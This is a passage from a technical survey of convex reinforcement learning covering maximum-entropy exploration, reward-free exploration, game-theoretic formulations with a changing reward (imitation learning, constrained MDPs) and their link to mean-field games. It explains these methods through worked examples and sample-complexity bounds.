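with a small positive σ. It is concave, its smoothness constant is at most 2/σ, and with S states it differs from the true entropy by at most Sσ. A smaller σ makes the approximation better but the function less smooth. Choosing σ = ε/(20S) gives β = 40S/ε, and the number of iterations becomes

T = (400S/ε²) ln(10 ln S/ε).

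For the three states of the two-branch example and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 560,000 iterations. The run above came within 0.02 nats of the maximum after one iteration. The formula covers the worst case over all environments, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical run takes.

### When the agent does not know the environment

If the agent has to learn the transition probabilities, the number of episodes it runs is a natural measure of efficiency. The best-response step adapts E³, an older exploration algorithm. A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. The agent plans in a model where every unknown state gives the maximum reward and the agent can never leave it. The resulting plan either does nearly as well in the real environment as any policy could, or soon takes the agent to an unknown state, where it gathers new data. Transition counts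 remain valid when the reward changes, so the agent keeps them from one iteration to the next.

The resulting bound for entropy, up to logarithmic factors and with A actions, is

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)²) + S³/ε⁶

episodes. The second term is the price of re-estimating the mixture's occupancy. About S/ε² iterations each need an estimate accurate to roughly ε²/S, and each estimate takes about S²/ε⁴ fresh episodes. Halving ε multiplies this term by 64.

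### The 2018 experiments

Hazan and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated control tasks: Pendulum, MountainCar (a car has to rock its way out of a valley) and Ant (a four-legged robot). The states are continuous, so they counted visits to the cells of a grid, 10 × 9 for MountainCar and 8 × 8 for Pendulum. For Ant, whose state has 29 dimensions, they kept the two position coordinates, reduced the other 27 to five with a random projection, and divided the resulting seven dimensions into bins, giving about 194 million cells.

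Neural networks trained with standard algorithms (REINFORCE for the two smaller tasks, Soft Actor-Critic for Ant) supplied the best responses. The reward came from −KL(q ‖ d) with a uniform target q, not from entropy itself. In all three tasks the entropy of the mixture rose over the iterations. As the mixture grew, Ant also reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time, over 20 runs. The paper calls the experiments preliminary. The baseline was weak because it chose actions at random, and the theorems do not cover neural-network planners, so the experiments are best read as showing that the loop can run at this scale.

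### Faster rates

*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for lengthy re-estimation. In its algorithm, EntGame, the agent keeps one running count for every state-action pair, starting from 1. The reward for a pair is the logarithm of one over its share of the counts. In each iteration, the agent plans for that reward, with a bonus for poorly known transitions, runs a single episode, and updates the counts. It finally returns an even mixture of all the policies. One episode per iteration is enough because only the average occupancy over the whole run has to be accurate, and starting the counts at 1 smooths the estimate. The paper derives EntGame as a game between a forecaster and a sampler, and MaxEnt is also a special case of a game.

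A variant, RegEntGame, also rewards randomness in the choice of actions while planning. For episodes of L steps, the numbers of episodes needed, without logarithmic factors, are:

| Algorithm | Episodes |
|---|---|
| MaxEnt | L⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ |
| EntGame | L⁴S²A/ε² + LSA/ε |
| RegEntGame | L²SA/ε² + L⁸S⁴A/ε |

The comparison with MaxEnt is inexact, because Tiapkin and colleagues converted its bound from the discounted setting, and they add up the entropies at each step of the episode, while Hazan and colleagues take the entropy of the average over steps. RegEntGame's advantage appears only at extreme accuracy, because its bound has a second term that accounts for an initial exploration phase. In an environment with 31 states and 20 steps, the size used in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments, its bound beats EntGame's only for ε below about 10⁻⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms.

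*Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs* (2026) uses Frank-Wolfe for a related goal, estimating transition probabilities. Its analysis takes the agent's visit frequencies as the current Frank-Wolfe point and gives an error of order t^(−1/2) after t steps, provided that every state can be reached from every other.

### Several agents, or a single policy

A mixture of policies suits parallel simulation, because each component can run on its own copy of the environment. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, start from an identity for m agents:

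entropy of the mixture = average entropy of the agents + average KL divergence of each agent from the mixture.

If one agent in the two-branch example always goes left and another always goes right, each has an entropy of 0.325 and a divergence of 0.9 ln 2 ≈ 0.624 from the mixture. These add up to the maximum entropy, 0.949, so a group of agents can be diverse even when each agent is predictable. De Paola and colleagues also prove a bound by which low-entropy distributions need fewer samples for an accurate empirical entropy, which favours specialised agents.

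The agents train together by policy gradient instead of Frank-Wolfe, and are scored on the entropy of the visits they actually make in a few runs. In gridworlds with 43 states, teams of two or six agents visited more states, and more evenly, than one agent given the same number of runs. A separate learner then trained on the collected data, without further interaction, to reach chosen goal states. It succeeded for far more goals with the team's data than with a single agent's.

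*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) instead computes a single stochastic policy, without visit counts, to maximise the entropy of the long-run average state-action occupancy. If the objective also includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, the optimal policy's occupancy is the product of two eigenvectors of a matrix built from the transitions, the reference policy and the reward. One eigenvector summarises where each state-action pair can lead, and the other how the agent reaches it. Because the reward also depends on the occupancy, the method combines the two relations into one update, and the paper proves that repeating this update converges. The method then makes the resulting policy the new reference and starts again, until the penalty vanishes.

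Their algorithm, EVE, was competitive with MaxEnt and similar methods in gridworlds. It assumes that transitions are deterministic, that the agent knows or has modelled them both forwards and backwards, and that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which is not true in the two-branch example.

### Does high entropy mean that the agent visits every state?

Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, object that the Frank-Wolfe method does not maximise the entropy of visited states. Entropy is a sum over states, so it can be high even if the agent never visits one of them. With 100 states, an agent that spreads its visits evenly over 99 and never sees the last falls only ln(100/99), about 0.01 nats, short of the maximum. An algorithm guaranteed to come within 0.02 nats of the maximum may therefore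 miss a state.

An exact maximiser visits every reachable state, because the slope of entropy is infinite at zero occupancy, but it can visit some states extremely rarely. Suppose each episode has two steps, counted equally, and begins in a hall. One action leads to one of 100 rooms at random. The other leads to a special room with probability 0.1 and otherwise back to the hall. An agent that always takes the second action spends 5% of its time in the special room. The entropy maximiser spends only a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻²¹ there, because attempts to reach the special room mostly add visits to the hall, which already accounts for half of all visits.

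A better reply is to change the utility. Hazan and colleagues' alternative, −KL(q ‖ d) with a uniform q, amounts to maximising the sum of ln d(s). The gradient of that sum is 1/d(s), and the condition for an optimum d\* becomes

Σₛ d(s)/d\*(s) ≤ S  for every occupancy measure d.

No single term can exceed S, so d\* gives each state at least 1/S of the highest visit frequency any policy can achieve. In the example, this guarantees that at least about 0.05% of the time is spent in the special room. The utility is still concave, and Frank-Wolfe applies after smoothing.

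Tarbouriech and colleagues consider maximising the smallest occupancy instead. That function is not smooth, so they use a different optimisation method, and the resulting bound grows polynomially with the inverse of the best achievable minimum. Their own algorithm, GOSPRL, sets a required number of visits for each state-action pair rather than looking for one good distribution. It plans the quickest route to any state that still needs visits, and repeats. Visiting every pair once takes on the order of D^(3/2)S²A steps, where D is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. When they required ten visits to every pair in environments of 6, 24 and 43 states, GOSPRL consistently finished, while an entropy-maximising algorithm struggled. With one required visit, the algorithms performed comparably.

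Even perfect coverage would not ensure that the agent learns anything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with the same geometry as the two branches. An action called TEST always leads to the same side, which depends on an unknown fact about the world. Another action, RANDOM, leads to either side with equal probability. Taking TEST once reveals the fact, but every entropy maximiser always chooses RANDOM, and the states it visits give no information about the fact. The example allows only one run, whereas Hazan and colleagues' agent can restart any number of times and would learn the transitions while training.

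### Is a maximum-entropy policy a good basis for later tasks?

Much of the interest in entropy comes from the hope that an agent can explore once and then solve any later task. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) formalised this idea in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first gathers data without any reward, and must then compute a near-optimal policy for any given reward from that data alone. For each state and time step, their algorithm trains policies to reach that state at that step. It then collects data by sampling uniformly from all these policies. It needs about L⁵S²A/ε² episodes for small ε.

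They argue that MaxEnt would need many more samples. Suppose that some policy visits a state over 4S times as often as the approximate maximiser does. Mixing in that policy with a weight of order 1/S would raise the objective by order 1/S. Ruling out such gaps therefore requires an optimisation error of order 1/S, and substituting ε = 1/S into S²A/ε³ gives a number of samples that grows as S⁵.

The objective in this argument is the average of ln d(s), not entropy, and the hall example shows that even exactly maximising entropy gives no comparable guarantee. Jin and colleagues also say that S⁵ is sufficient but that they have not shown it to be necessary. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) nevertheless restates it as a requirement. However, the calculation also leaves out the S³/ε⁶ term in Hazan and colleagues' bound for entropy, which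 would grow faster, as S⁹, at the same accuracy.

Ridel and Cohen keep the convex formulation but replace entropy with the sum of ln d over states, actions and time steps, because its optimum visits each state-action pair at each time step in proportion to how reachable it is. They approach this optimum with one run of an online-learning algorithm on a changing reward, whereas an earlier Frank-Wolfe method had to restart a learner at every iteration. If the later reward comes from a known class of moderate size, about L³SA/ε² episodes are enough for small ε. They prove that if the reward can be anything, every algorithm needs at least on the order of L³S²A/ε² episodes. RegEntGame's leading term is smaller than this lower bound by a factor of LS, so for small enough ε, the data an agent gathers while finding an entropy maximiser is not in general enough to plan for every reward to the same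 accuracy.

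## How does a nonlinear goal become a game against a changing reward?

The Frank-Wolfe method reaches a nonlinear goal by changing the reward after every new policy. Zahavy and colleagues treat this method as one case of a two-player game between the agent, which does ordinary reinforcement learning on the current reward, and the reward player, the part of the algorithm that sets the next reward from the agent's past behaviour. If both play well, the average of the agent's policies solves the original problem. Several methods for imitation and for safety constraints have this form, some of which predate the general theory by more than a decade.

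### From a concave utility to a game

Picture the graph of a concave utility F with a flat sheet resting on top of it. The sheet's slope is a reward r, and its height at the occupancy measure d is

L(d, r) = ⟨r, d⟩ + c(r),  where c(r) = max_y [F(y) − ⟨r, y⟩].

The offset c(r) is the smallest one that keeps the sheet on or above F everywhere. No such sheet passes below F(d), and the sheet that touches the graph at d passes exactly through it, so

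F(d) = min_r L(d, r).

The offset is a Fenchel conjugate in light disguise. The conjugate of a convex cost f is f\*(λ) = max_y [⟨λ, y⟩ − f(y)], and putting f = −F and λ = −r gives c(r) = f\*(−r). Maximising F then means solving

max_d min_r L(d, r) = min_r max_d L(d, r),

where d ranges over the occupancy polytope and r over the gradients of F. The two sides are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem, because L is linear in d and convex in r. For a fixed r the offset is a constant, so the best d is simply a best response to r.

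*No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (Wang, Abernethy and Levy, 2021) proves that an approximate equilibrium of this game gives an approximate optimum of the original function, with the same error. The argument requires F to be concave, because otherwise the minimum over r gives the lowest concave function above F instead of F.

### The meta-algorithm

In round k, the reward player picks a reward r_k using the occupancy measures of earlier rounds. The agent then picks a policy, with occupancy measure d_k. After K rounds, the algorithm outputs the average d̄ of all the d_k, which is the occupancy measure of a mixture policy.

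The quality of d̄ depends on both players' regret. Let V denote the average payoff L that the players reached. The agent's average regret is how far above V the average payoff would have been with the best single policy in hindsight, and the reward player's is how far below V it would have been with the best single reward in hindsight.

Because L is linear in d, the average of L(d_k, r) over the rounds is L(d̄, r). The best single reward would have brought this down to F(d̄), so F(d̄) = V − (reward player's regret). Now suppose the agent had used the optimum d\* in every round. Each payoff L(d\*, r_k) would have been at least F(d\*), so V ≥ F(d\*) − (agent's regret). Together,

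F(d\*) − F(d̄) ≤ agent's average regret + reward player's average regret.

Zahavy and colleagues take this theorem from a 2017 paper by Jacob Abernethy and Jun-Kun Wang. *Understanding Modern Techniques in Optimization* (2021) gives a version that weights some rounds more than others. Many online learning algorithms have an average regret of order 1/√K, and when two of them play against each other, the error shrinks at that rate.

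### Matching an expert, round by round

Take again the expert who goes left 70% of the time in the two-branch example, so that d_E = (0.1, 0.63, 0.27). With the squared distance as the yardstick, F(d) = −‖d − d_E‖² = −1.62(p − 0.7)², and the payoff works out as

L(d, r) = ⟨r, d − d_E⟩ + ‖r‖²/4.

The first term is the agent's return minus the expert's. The reward player lowers this difference by rewarding whatever the expert does more often than the agent. The second term penalizes large rewards.

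The reward player responds to the average of all past rounds, p̄. Its best reward is 1.8(0.7 − p̄) on the left, the negative of that on the right, and zero at the start state. The agent plays a best response to each reward. The first reward is zero everywhere, and the agent happens to begin with left.

| Round | Average p before | Reward on the left | Policy | Average p after | Shortfall of the average |
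|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | left | 1 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.54 | right | 0.5 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.36 | left | 0.667 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.06 | left | 0.75 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.09 | right | 0.6 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | left | 0.667 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.667 | 0.06 | left | 0.714 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 0.714 | −0.03 | right | 0.625 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 0.625 | 0.14 | left | 0.667 | 0.002 |
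| 10 | 0.667 | 0.06 | left | 0.7 | 0 |

After ten rounds the average is exactly 0.7. The next reward is zero everywhere, so the agent may go either way, and the average moves away from 0.7 again. But the number of rounds in which the agent goes left stays within 0.7 of its target, 0.7K, so the shortfall after K rounds is at most 0.79/K².

The theorem's bound is looser than this. Over the ten rounds, the reward player's average regret is 0.153 and the agent's is −0.118, so the theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most their sum, 0.035. The agent's regret can be negative because the agent sees each reward before choosing a policy, whereas regret compares it with a single policy used in every round.

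### Choosing the players

The reward player in the table uses follow-the-leader, which picks the reward that would have done best over all past rounds. Since the past payoffs average to L(d̄, r), that reward is the slope of the tangent at d̄, or the shadow reward. Follow-the-leader against a best response is the Frank-Wolfe method. If F is smooth, then c is strongly convex, so the reward player's total regret grows only logarithmically. Wang and colleagues get an error of order 1/K by weighting round t by t. The newest policy then makes up 2/(t + 1) of the weighted average, which is nearly the same schedule that removed the logarithm from the Frank-Wolfe bound.

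Mirror descent changes the reward more gradually, moving it a limited distance from its last value in the direction that would have lowered the last payoff. In the example, with step size η and ordinary distance, the new reward is r − η(d_k − d_E + r/2), so the reward falls wherever the agent's latest policy went more often than the expert. The average regret is of order 1/√K. Mirror descent suits utilities with kinks, where the gradient at the average can jump from one extreme to another. A variant called multiplicative weights represents the reward as positive weights and rescales them by exponential factors.

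An agent that plays an exact best response in every round has an average regret of at most zero. A learning agent can only approximate a best response, and greater accuracy takes more samples. Suppose the reward player's average regret over K rounds falls as 1/K, and the agent solves round k to accuracy 1/k, which takes about k² samples. Reaching an error of ε then takes about 1/ε rounds and on the order of 1/ε³ samples in total. If the reward player's average regret falls only as 1/√K, a similar calculation gives a total of order 1/ε⁴.

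Zahavy and colleagues therefore also consider agents that update the policy once per round instead of fully solving each round's problem. Their main example is UCRL2, which keeps a set of transition models consistent with the data and plans using the most favourable one. They bound its average regret by order DS√(A/K), ignoring logarithms, where D is the travel time between the two states furthest apart. About D²S²A/ε² steps are therefore enough for a fixed probability of failure.

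Their proof is only a sketch, and its bound cannot hold in general. The bound is for an arbitrary sequence of rewards, where the agent recomputes its policy at every step and is judged by the reward it actually collects. Suppose there are two rooms, and at each step the reward is 1 in the room the agent is not in and 0 in the room it is in. The best policy for each of these rewards averages 1 per step, but the agent collects nothing. Episodes avoid the problem because each policy runs from start to finish under one reward, and Zahavy and colleagues cite regret bounds of order 1/√K for that setting.

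They also acknowledge that their sample bounds assume the reward player is given the agent's occupancy measure, when in practice it has to estimate the measure from visits. Making a fresh estimate for every policy brings the total back to about 1/ε³ trajectories. They conjectured that an agent could reach 1/ε² by using old data to learn the transitions and then computing occupancies from the learned model.

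Later work supports the conjecture. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues, 2025) proves near-optimal regret with no prior knowledge of the transitions. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) proves a 1/ε² bound for environments with too many states to list, if the transitions have a known low-dimensional structure. The bound includes an additional error that depends on the class of policies.

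### Earlier methods as special cases

Zahavy and colleagues sort a number of existing methods by their utility and their players:

| Method | Utility | Reward player | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning (projection algorithm) | minus the squared distance from d_E | follow-the-leader | best response |
| Multiplicative-weights apprenticeship learning | minus the largest gap between d and d_E | multiplicative weights | best response |
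| Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) | minus a divergence from d_E | follow-the-leader | policy-gradient steps |
| Constrained Markov decision processes | return, with limits on costs | mirror descent | standard learner |
| MaxEnt | state entropy | follow-the-leader | best response |

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced apprenticeship learning in 2004 for tasks that an expert can demonstrate but whose reward nobody can write down. An agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure earns as much as the expert under every fixed reward, including the unknown true one. When the utility is the negative distance −‖d − d_E‖, the game's payoff is ⟨r, d − d_E⟩ for rewards r of limited size, and the reward player searches for the reward under which the expert beats the agent by the most.

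Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm is Frank-Wolfe with the reward d_E − d̄, which matches the reward in the table of rounds except for a factor of two. They also proposed a max-margin algorithm, which Zahavy and colleagues show is a variant of Frank-Wolfe that reweights all the policies found so far each time it adds one. In the two-branch example, it would give left a weight of 0.7 and right a weight of 0.3 as soon as it had both. On a polytope, with a smooth and strongly concave utility, this variant reduces the shortfall by at least a constant factor per round. That would explain why Abbeel and Ng found it faster in their experiments.

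Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's multiplicative-weights algorithm keeps a weight for each way the agent can differ from the expert and raises the weights where the gaps are largest.

GAIL works with neural networks, and it never computes an occupancy measure. A network called a discriminator learns to tell the agent's visits from the expert's, and the agent earns more where its behaviour passes for the expert's. Let D(s) be the probability that an ideal discriminator assigns to the agent,

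D(s) = d(s) / (d(s) + d_E(s)).

Zahavy and colleagues start from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of d and d_E from their midpoint. The gradient of its negative is −½ ln D(s) plus a constant, where D is the discriminator, so training the discriminator can estimate the shadow reward from samples. If the agent goes left half the time and the expert 70% of the time, −ln D is 0.88 on the left and 0.47 on the right, so the agent shifts towards the left. Once d matches d_E, D is ½ everywhere and every state gives the same reward.

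GAIL doesn't match follow-the-leader exactly, because it usually updates its discriminator on the latest policy's data rather than on the average of all past policies. The theorem about averages therefore doesn't directly cover GAIL.

### Constraints

A constrained Markov decision process fits the game if the limit C on the cost ⟨c₀, d⟩ becomes part of the utility, with F set to minus infinity wherever d breaks it. With r₀ as the task reward, the payoff is

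⟨r₀, d⟩ − μ(⟨c₀, d⟩ − C),  μ ≥ 0,

and the reward player controls a single number, the multiplier μ. The agent's reward is r₀ − μc₀. Under mirror descent μ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. In the earlier example, where each visit to the left earns 1 and costs 1, the left pays 1 − μ, and μ hovers around 1 while the average policy approaches the limit.

A limit can also be nonlinear. An agent might have to explore while keeping the KL divergence between its occupancy measure and an expert's below some value. For a convex constraint g(d) ≤ 0, the obvious step is to rewrite g through its own conjugate, but this puts a product μv into the payoff, where v is a slope of g, and the payoff is then no longer convex in the reward player's variables. Zahavy and colleagues replace the product by a single variable ζ = μv. The constraint contributes

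−⟨ζ, d⟩ + μ g\*(ζ/μ),

which is linear in d and jointly convex in ζ and μ. The agent receives the reward r − ζ and can use the same learning algorithm as before.

The reward player has fewer algorithms to choose from. Follow-the-leader can fail because the best multiplier is infinite when the average breaks the constraint. Zahavy and colleagues suggest mirror descent on all the reward player's variables together. They also mention a version with a separate player for μ, but don't analyse its regret.

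### Why the optimal reward is not enough

In the expert-matching game, the reward at the optimum is zero everywhere, so freezing it there makes every policy optimal, as with state entropy. Freezing the reward omits the equilibrium condition that the reward player must also be making its best choice. Zero is its best choice only at p = 0.7, and if the agent always went left, the reward player would start rewarding right.

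In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that a standard algorithm can solve a constrained problem once the optimal multipliers are found and fixed to form a single reward. This approach can come close when a limit is so extreme that one reward dominates. On simulated robots with less extreme limits, agents with fixed multipliers did worse than agents trained with ReLOAD, which keeps adjusting the reward.

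A drawback of changing the reward is that only the average is sure to converge. In the expert-matching game, as in MaxEnt, the individual policies never improve. The policies "always left" (a shortfall of 0.146) and "always right" (0.794) keep recurring however long the game runs. Small steps don't necessarily help. Suppose one player adjusts x to lower the product xy and the other adjusts y to raise it, each with gradient steps of size η. Every round multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium (0, 0) by 1 + η², so they spiral outwards.

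Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its body below a height limit. The learning curve looked steady when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the figure alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

A mixture policy avoids this problem in theory, but the agent has to store every policy and draw one at random, so a limit on its behaviour holds only on average over the draws. If an agent may take a rewarding action at most half the time, an equal mixture of "always take it" and "never take it" meets the limit on average, but in half of its runs the agent takes the action every time. Averaging the parameters of the policies' neural networks is not a substitute for the mixture, because the averaged network can behave quite differently.

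### Guarantees for the last policy

In the expert-matching game, the term ‖r‖²/4 pulls the reward towards zero, so d and r spiral in towards a solution if both players take small enough gradient steps. Games that come from linear constraints have no such term, so methods that guarantee a good last policy for them either change the steps or add damping.

In ReLOAD, each player replaces its latest gradient g_k with 2g_k − g_{k−1}, which extrapolates the recent trend and makes the players spiral inwards. Both players have to do this, because the game can still cycle if only one does. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last policy converges in the convex formulation of the constrained problem, but they give no general rate and leave other concave utilities to future work. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, but with them the oscillations still shrank considerably, and the walking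 figure learned to move forward on its knees.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a quadratic penalty for violating the constraints. After about 1/ε⁶ policy-gradient evaluations, the last policy's return is within ε of the best, and it violates each constraint by at most ε. On simulated robot tasks, the method did about as well as heavily engineered alternatives.

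*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about 1/ε² and drops the assumption that the agent can start in any state. It adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, which makes the best response to each reward unique. The final multipliers then determine a policy, which avoids the scalarization fallacy. But the bonus slightly changes the objective, which introduces a small bias that shrinks with the bonus.

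The 1/ε² method must solve a reinforcement learning problem almost completely for each new reward. With only m policy updates per reward, Lu and colleagues obtain 1/ε^(2 + 3/2ᵐ), provided they solve the first problem accurately. This bound is 1/ε^3.5 for one update and about 1/ε^2.4 for three, so most of the gain comes from the first few updates.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, maximise a nonlinear utility, the entropy of the state-action occupancy, under a convex constraint. They replace the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty on the squared violation, and the agent follows the gradient of the penalised utility. Under conditions on the policy class, the last policy is close to optimal and nearly satisfies the constraint. They object to guarantees for the average over policies, partly because a policy under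 the limit can cancel out another policy's violation.

According to Lin and colleagues, this method needs about 1/ε⁶ samples. Their own bound of 1/ε² for concave utilities applies only to the mixture policy. The assumptions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the reported sample count is much higher for a good last policy than for a good mixture policy.

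## In what sense is the problem a mean-field game?

The game against a changing reward has two players. Geist and colleagues describe the same problem as a game among infinitely many identical agents, in which the reward for a state depends on how crowded it is. The reward changes as the agents move, so no second player has to set it. With this formulation, one can use a second family of algorithms and check how good a policy is without knowing the optimum.

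### A game with a continuum of players

A game with thousands of players is usually too large to analyse player by player. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, introduced mean-field games in the mid-2000s to make such games tractable. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) describes the idea as replacing the population with one representative agent coupled to the population's distribution. Each agent's reward depends on that distribution, but no single agent is large enough to change it.

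Let R(s,a,d) be the reward for taking action a in state s when the population has occupancy measure d. If everyone follows the policy π, a single agent that switches to π′ earns ⟨d_π′, R(·, d_π)⟩. The exploitability of π is the most that such an agent could gain:

φ(π) = max over π′ of ⟨d_π′, R(·, d_π)⟩ − ⟨d_π, R(·, d_π)⟩.

A policy with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium. The game is monotone if, for any two distributions d₁ and d₂,

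⟨d₁ − d₂, R(·, d₁) − R(·, d₂)⟩ ≤ 0.

Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, interpret this condition as an aversion to crowds. When the population moves towards some states, rewards there fall relative to rewards in the states it left.

### Maximisers are equilibria

Geist and colleagues set the population's reward to the gradient of the utility, R(·, d) = ∇F(d), which is the shadow reward. The population is only an interpretation of a single policy's occupancy measure, which gives the share of the population in each state.

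In the two-branch example with state entropy as the utility, the less crowded side gives a higher reward. If 80% of the crowd goes left, the reward per visit is −0.67 on the left and 0.71 on the right, so an agent that switches to always going right gains about 1.00. When the crowd splits evenly (p = 0.5), both sides give the same reward and no agent can gain by switching. One agent could then go left every time without changing the rewards, but if the whole crowd did so, the right side would give a much higher reward than the left.

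F is concave exactly when the game is monotone. If F is concave, its tangent at either of two points lies above F at the other:

F(d₂) ≤ F(d₁) + ⟨∇F(d₁), d₂ − d₁⟩ and F(d₁) ≤ F(d₂) + ⟨∇F(d₂), d₁ − d₂⟩.

Adding these two inequalities cancels the F terms and leaves the monotonicity condition. Conversely, suppose the game is monotone. Applying the condition to any two points on the segment from d₁ to d₂ shows that the slope of F never increases along it. Since d₁ and d₂ are arbitrary, F is concave.

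For a concave F, the maximisers are exactly the Nash equilibria. By the first-order condition from earlier, a maximiser d\* earns the highest possible return under the reward ∇F(d\*), so no agent can gain by switching and exploitability is zero. In the other direction, if exploitability is zero at d\*, concavity gives

F(d) ≤ F(d\*) + ⟨∇F(d\*), d − d\*⟩ ≤ F(d\*),

and d\* is a maximiser.

Only the second direction needs concavity. Suppose agents prefer to be where others are, and F is minus the entropy. An even split is still an equilibrium because both sides give the same reward, but it now has the lowest possible utility.

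An equilibrium maximises F, which is not always the same as maximising the crowd's average reward. For the expert who goes left 70% of the time, with the negative squared distance as the utility, the equilibrium is p = 0.7, where every reward is zero. At p = 0.6 the reward is 0.2 for going left and −0.2 for going right, and since more of the crowd goes left, the average is positive, at 0.04. A planner who wanted the highest average reward would choose p = 0.6. The planner is solving a different problem, called mean-field control, which is the subject of Carmona and Laurière's book.

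### Which mean-field games qualify

Convex reinforcement learning is a subclass of mean-field games, because the equivalence holds only for games with a potential, meaning that the reward is the gradient of some function F. When the reward is a gradient, crowding in one place affects the reward in a second place just as crowding in the second affects the reward in the first. Perolat and colleagues' predator–prey games, which have several populations, lack this symmetry because predators gain where there are prey, while prey lose where there are predators. These games can still be monotone, but they have no single F to maximise.

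The transition probabilities also must not depend on the population. If a crowded doorway slowed everyone down, a single agent choosing its best response would take the delay as given, but changing everyone's policy would change the delay, so zero exploitability would no longer imply that F is at its maximum.

Some mean-field algorithms use a different equilibrium, in which the representative agent joins a population that has already reached its long-run distribution. Geist and colleagues point out that these algorithms do not solve the discounted problem, because they ignore where the agent starts.

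### Fictitious play is Frank-Wolfe

Fictitious play is a method for repeated games in which each player responds optimally to the average of the others' past play. In a mean-field game, it computes a best response to the population's average occupancy measure and then adds that response to the average. When the reward is ∇F, these are exactly the steps of the Frank-Wolfe method. The earlier entropy run in the two-branch example, with weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, was therefore fictitious play. In each round, a new group joined the population and chose the branch that had been emptier on average.

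The link turns a bound on the shortfall in F into a bound on exploitability. Let G be the shortfall F(d\*) − F(d_π), let F be β-smooth, and let D be the largest distance between two occupancy measures. The gain from switching to some occupancy measure d′ is

⟨∇F(d_π), d′ − d_π⟩ = ⟨∇F(d\*), d′ − d_π⟩ + ⟨∇F(d_π) − ∇F(d\*), d′ − d_π⟩.

The first term on the right is at most G, because d\* is optimal and F is concave. The second is at most D times the difference between the two gradients, and for a smooth function that difference is at most √(2βG). Hence

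φ(π) ≤ G + D√(2βG).

With weights 2/(t + 1), Frank-Wolfe guarantees G ≤ 2βD²/(T + 1) after T iterations, so

φ(π) ≤ 2βD²/√(T + 1) + 2βD²/(T + 1),

which is of order 1/√T. The square root appears because a smooth function can still have a noticeable slope close to its maximum. At p = 0.56, where the entropy run ended, the shortfall is only 0.0065 nats but the exploitability is 0.12.

Concavity also gives G ≤ φ(π), so exploitability is an upper bound on G that we can compute without knowing the maximum of F. This requires computing one more best response.

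Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, proved that exploitability falls as 1/t in an idealised continuous-time version and conjectured a rate of 1/√T for ordinary iterations. Geist and colleagues' theorem matches the conjectured rate, but it requires a potential and a smooth F, so entropy must be smoothed before the theorem applies. Its weights also differ slightly from those of fictitious play. With the classical weights 1/(t + 1), the same argument gives a bound on G with an extra logarithmic factor.

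Much faster rates are possible in some games. Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games*, study agents that move through continuous space with random noise and face a penalty that increases with speed. If the algorithm searches for the best weight at each iteration, the shortfall shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. In their numerical example, reaching an exploitability of 10⁻⁴ took 3,379 seconds with the weights of fictitious play, 85 seconds with the standard Frank-Wolfe weights and 2.2 seconds with a search. The proof relies on the best response changing smoothly with the population, whereas in the two-branch example the best response jumps from "always left" to "always right" as p passes 0.5.

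### Online mirror descent

Perolat and colleagues' alternative avoids best responses. Each iteration of online mirror descent has three steps:

1. Compute the occupancy measure of the current policy and, from it, the current reward R.
2. Compute the policy's action values under that reward, meaning the expected return from taking each action and then following the policy.
3. Add these values, times a step size α, to a running total for each action. The new policy favours actions with higher totals, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the totals.

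Evaluating a policy takes less computation than finding an optimal one, and the algorithm stores a single table of totals instead of an average over past populations. Perolat and colleagues used the algorithm on games with hundreds of billions of states.

In the two-branch example with state entropy, the value of going left minus that of going right is 9 ln((1 − p)/p), where 9 is the discounted number of steps spent on a side. Each update therefore multiplies the log-odds of going left, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1 − 9α. With α = 0.01 and a start at p = 0.8, the policy goes left 63% of the time after ten updates and 50.3% after fifty. The policy itself converges, whereas every new policy in fictitious play is "always left" or "always right". But if α is above 2/9, each update overshoots an even split and the swings grow. Perolat and colleagues prove convergence for a continuous-time version, with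 infinitely small steps, so their proof does not rule out these growing swings.

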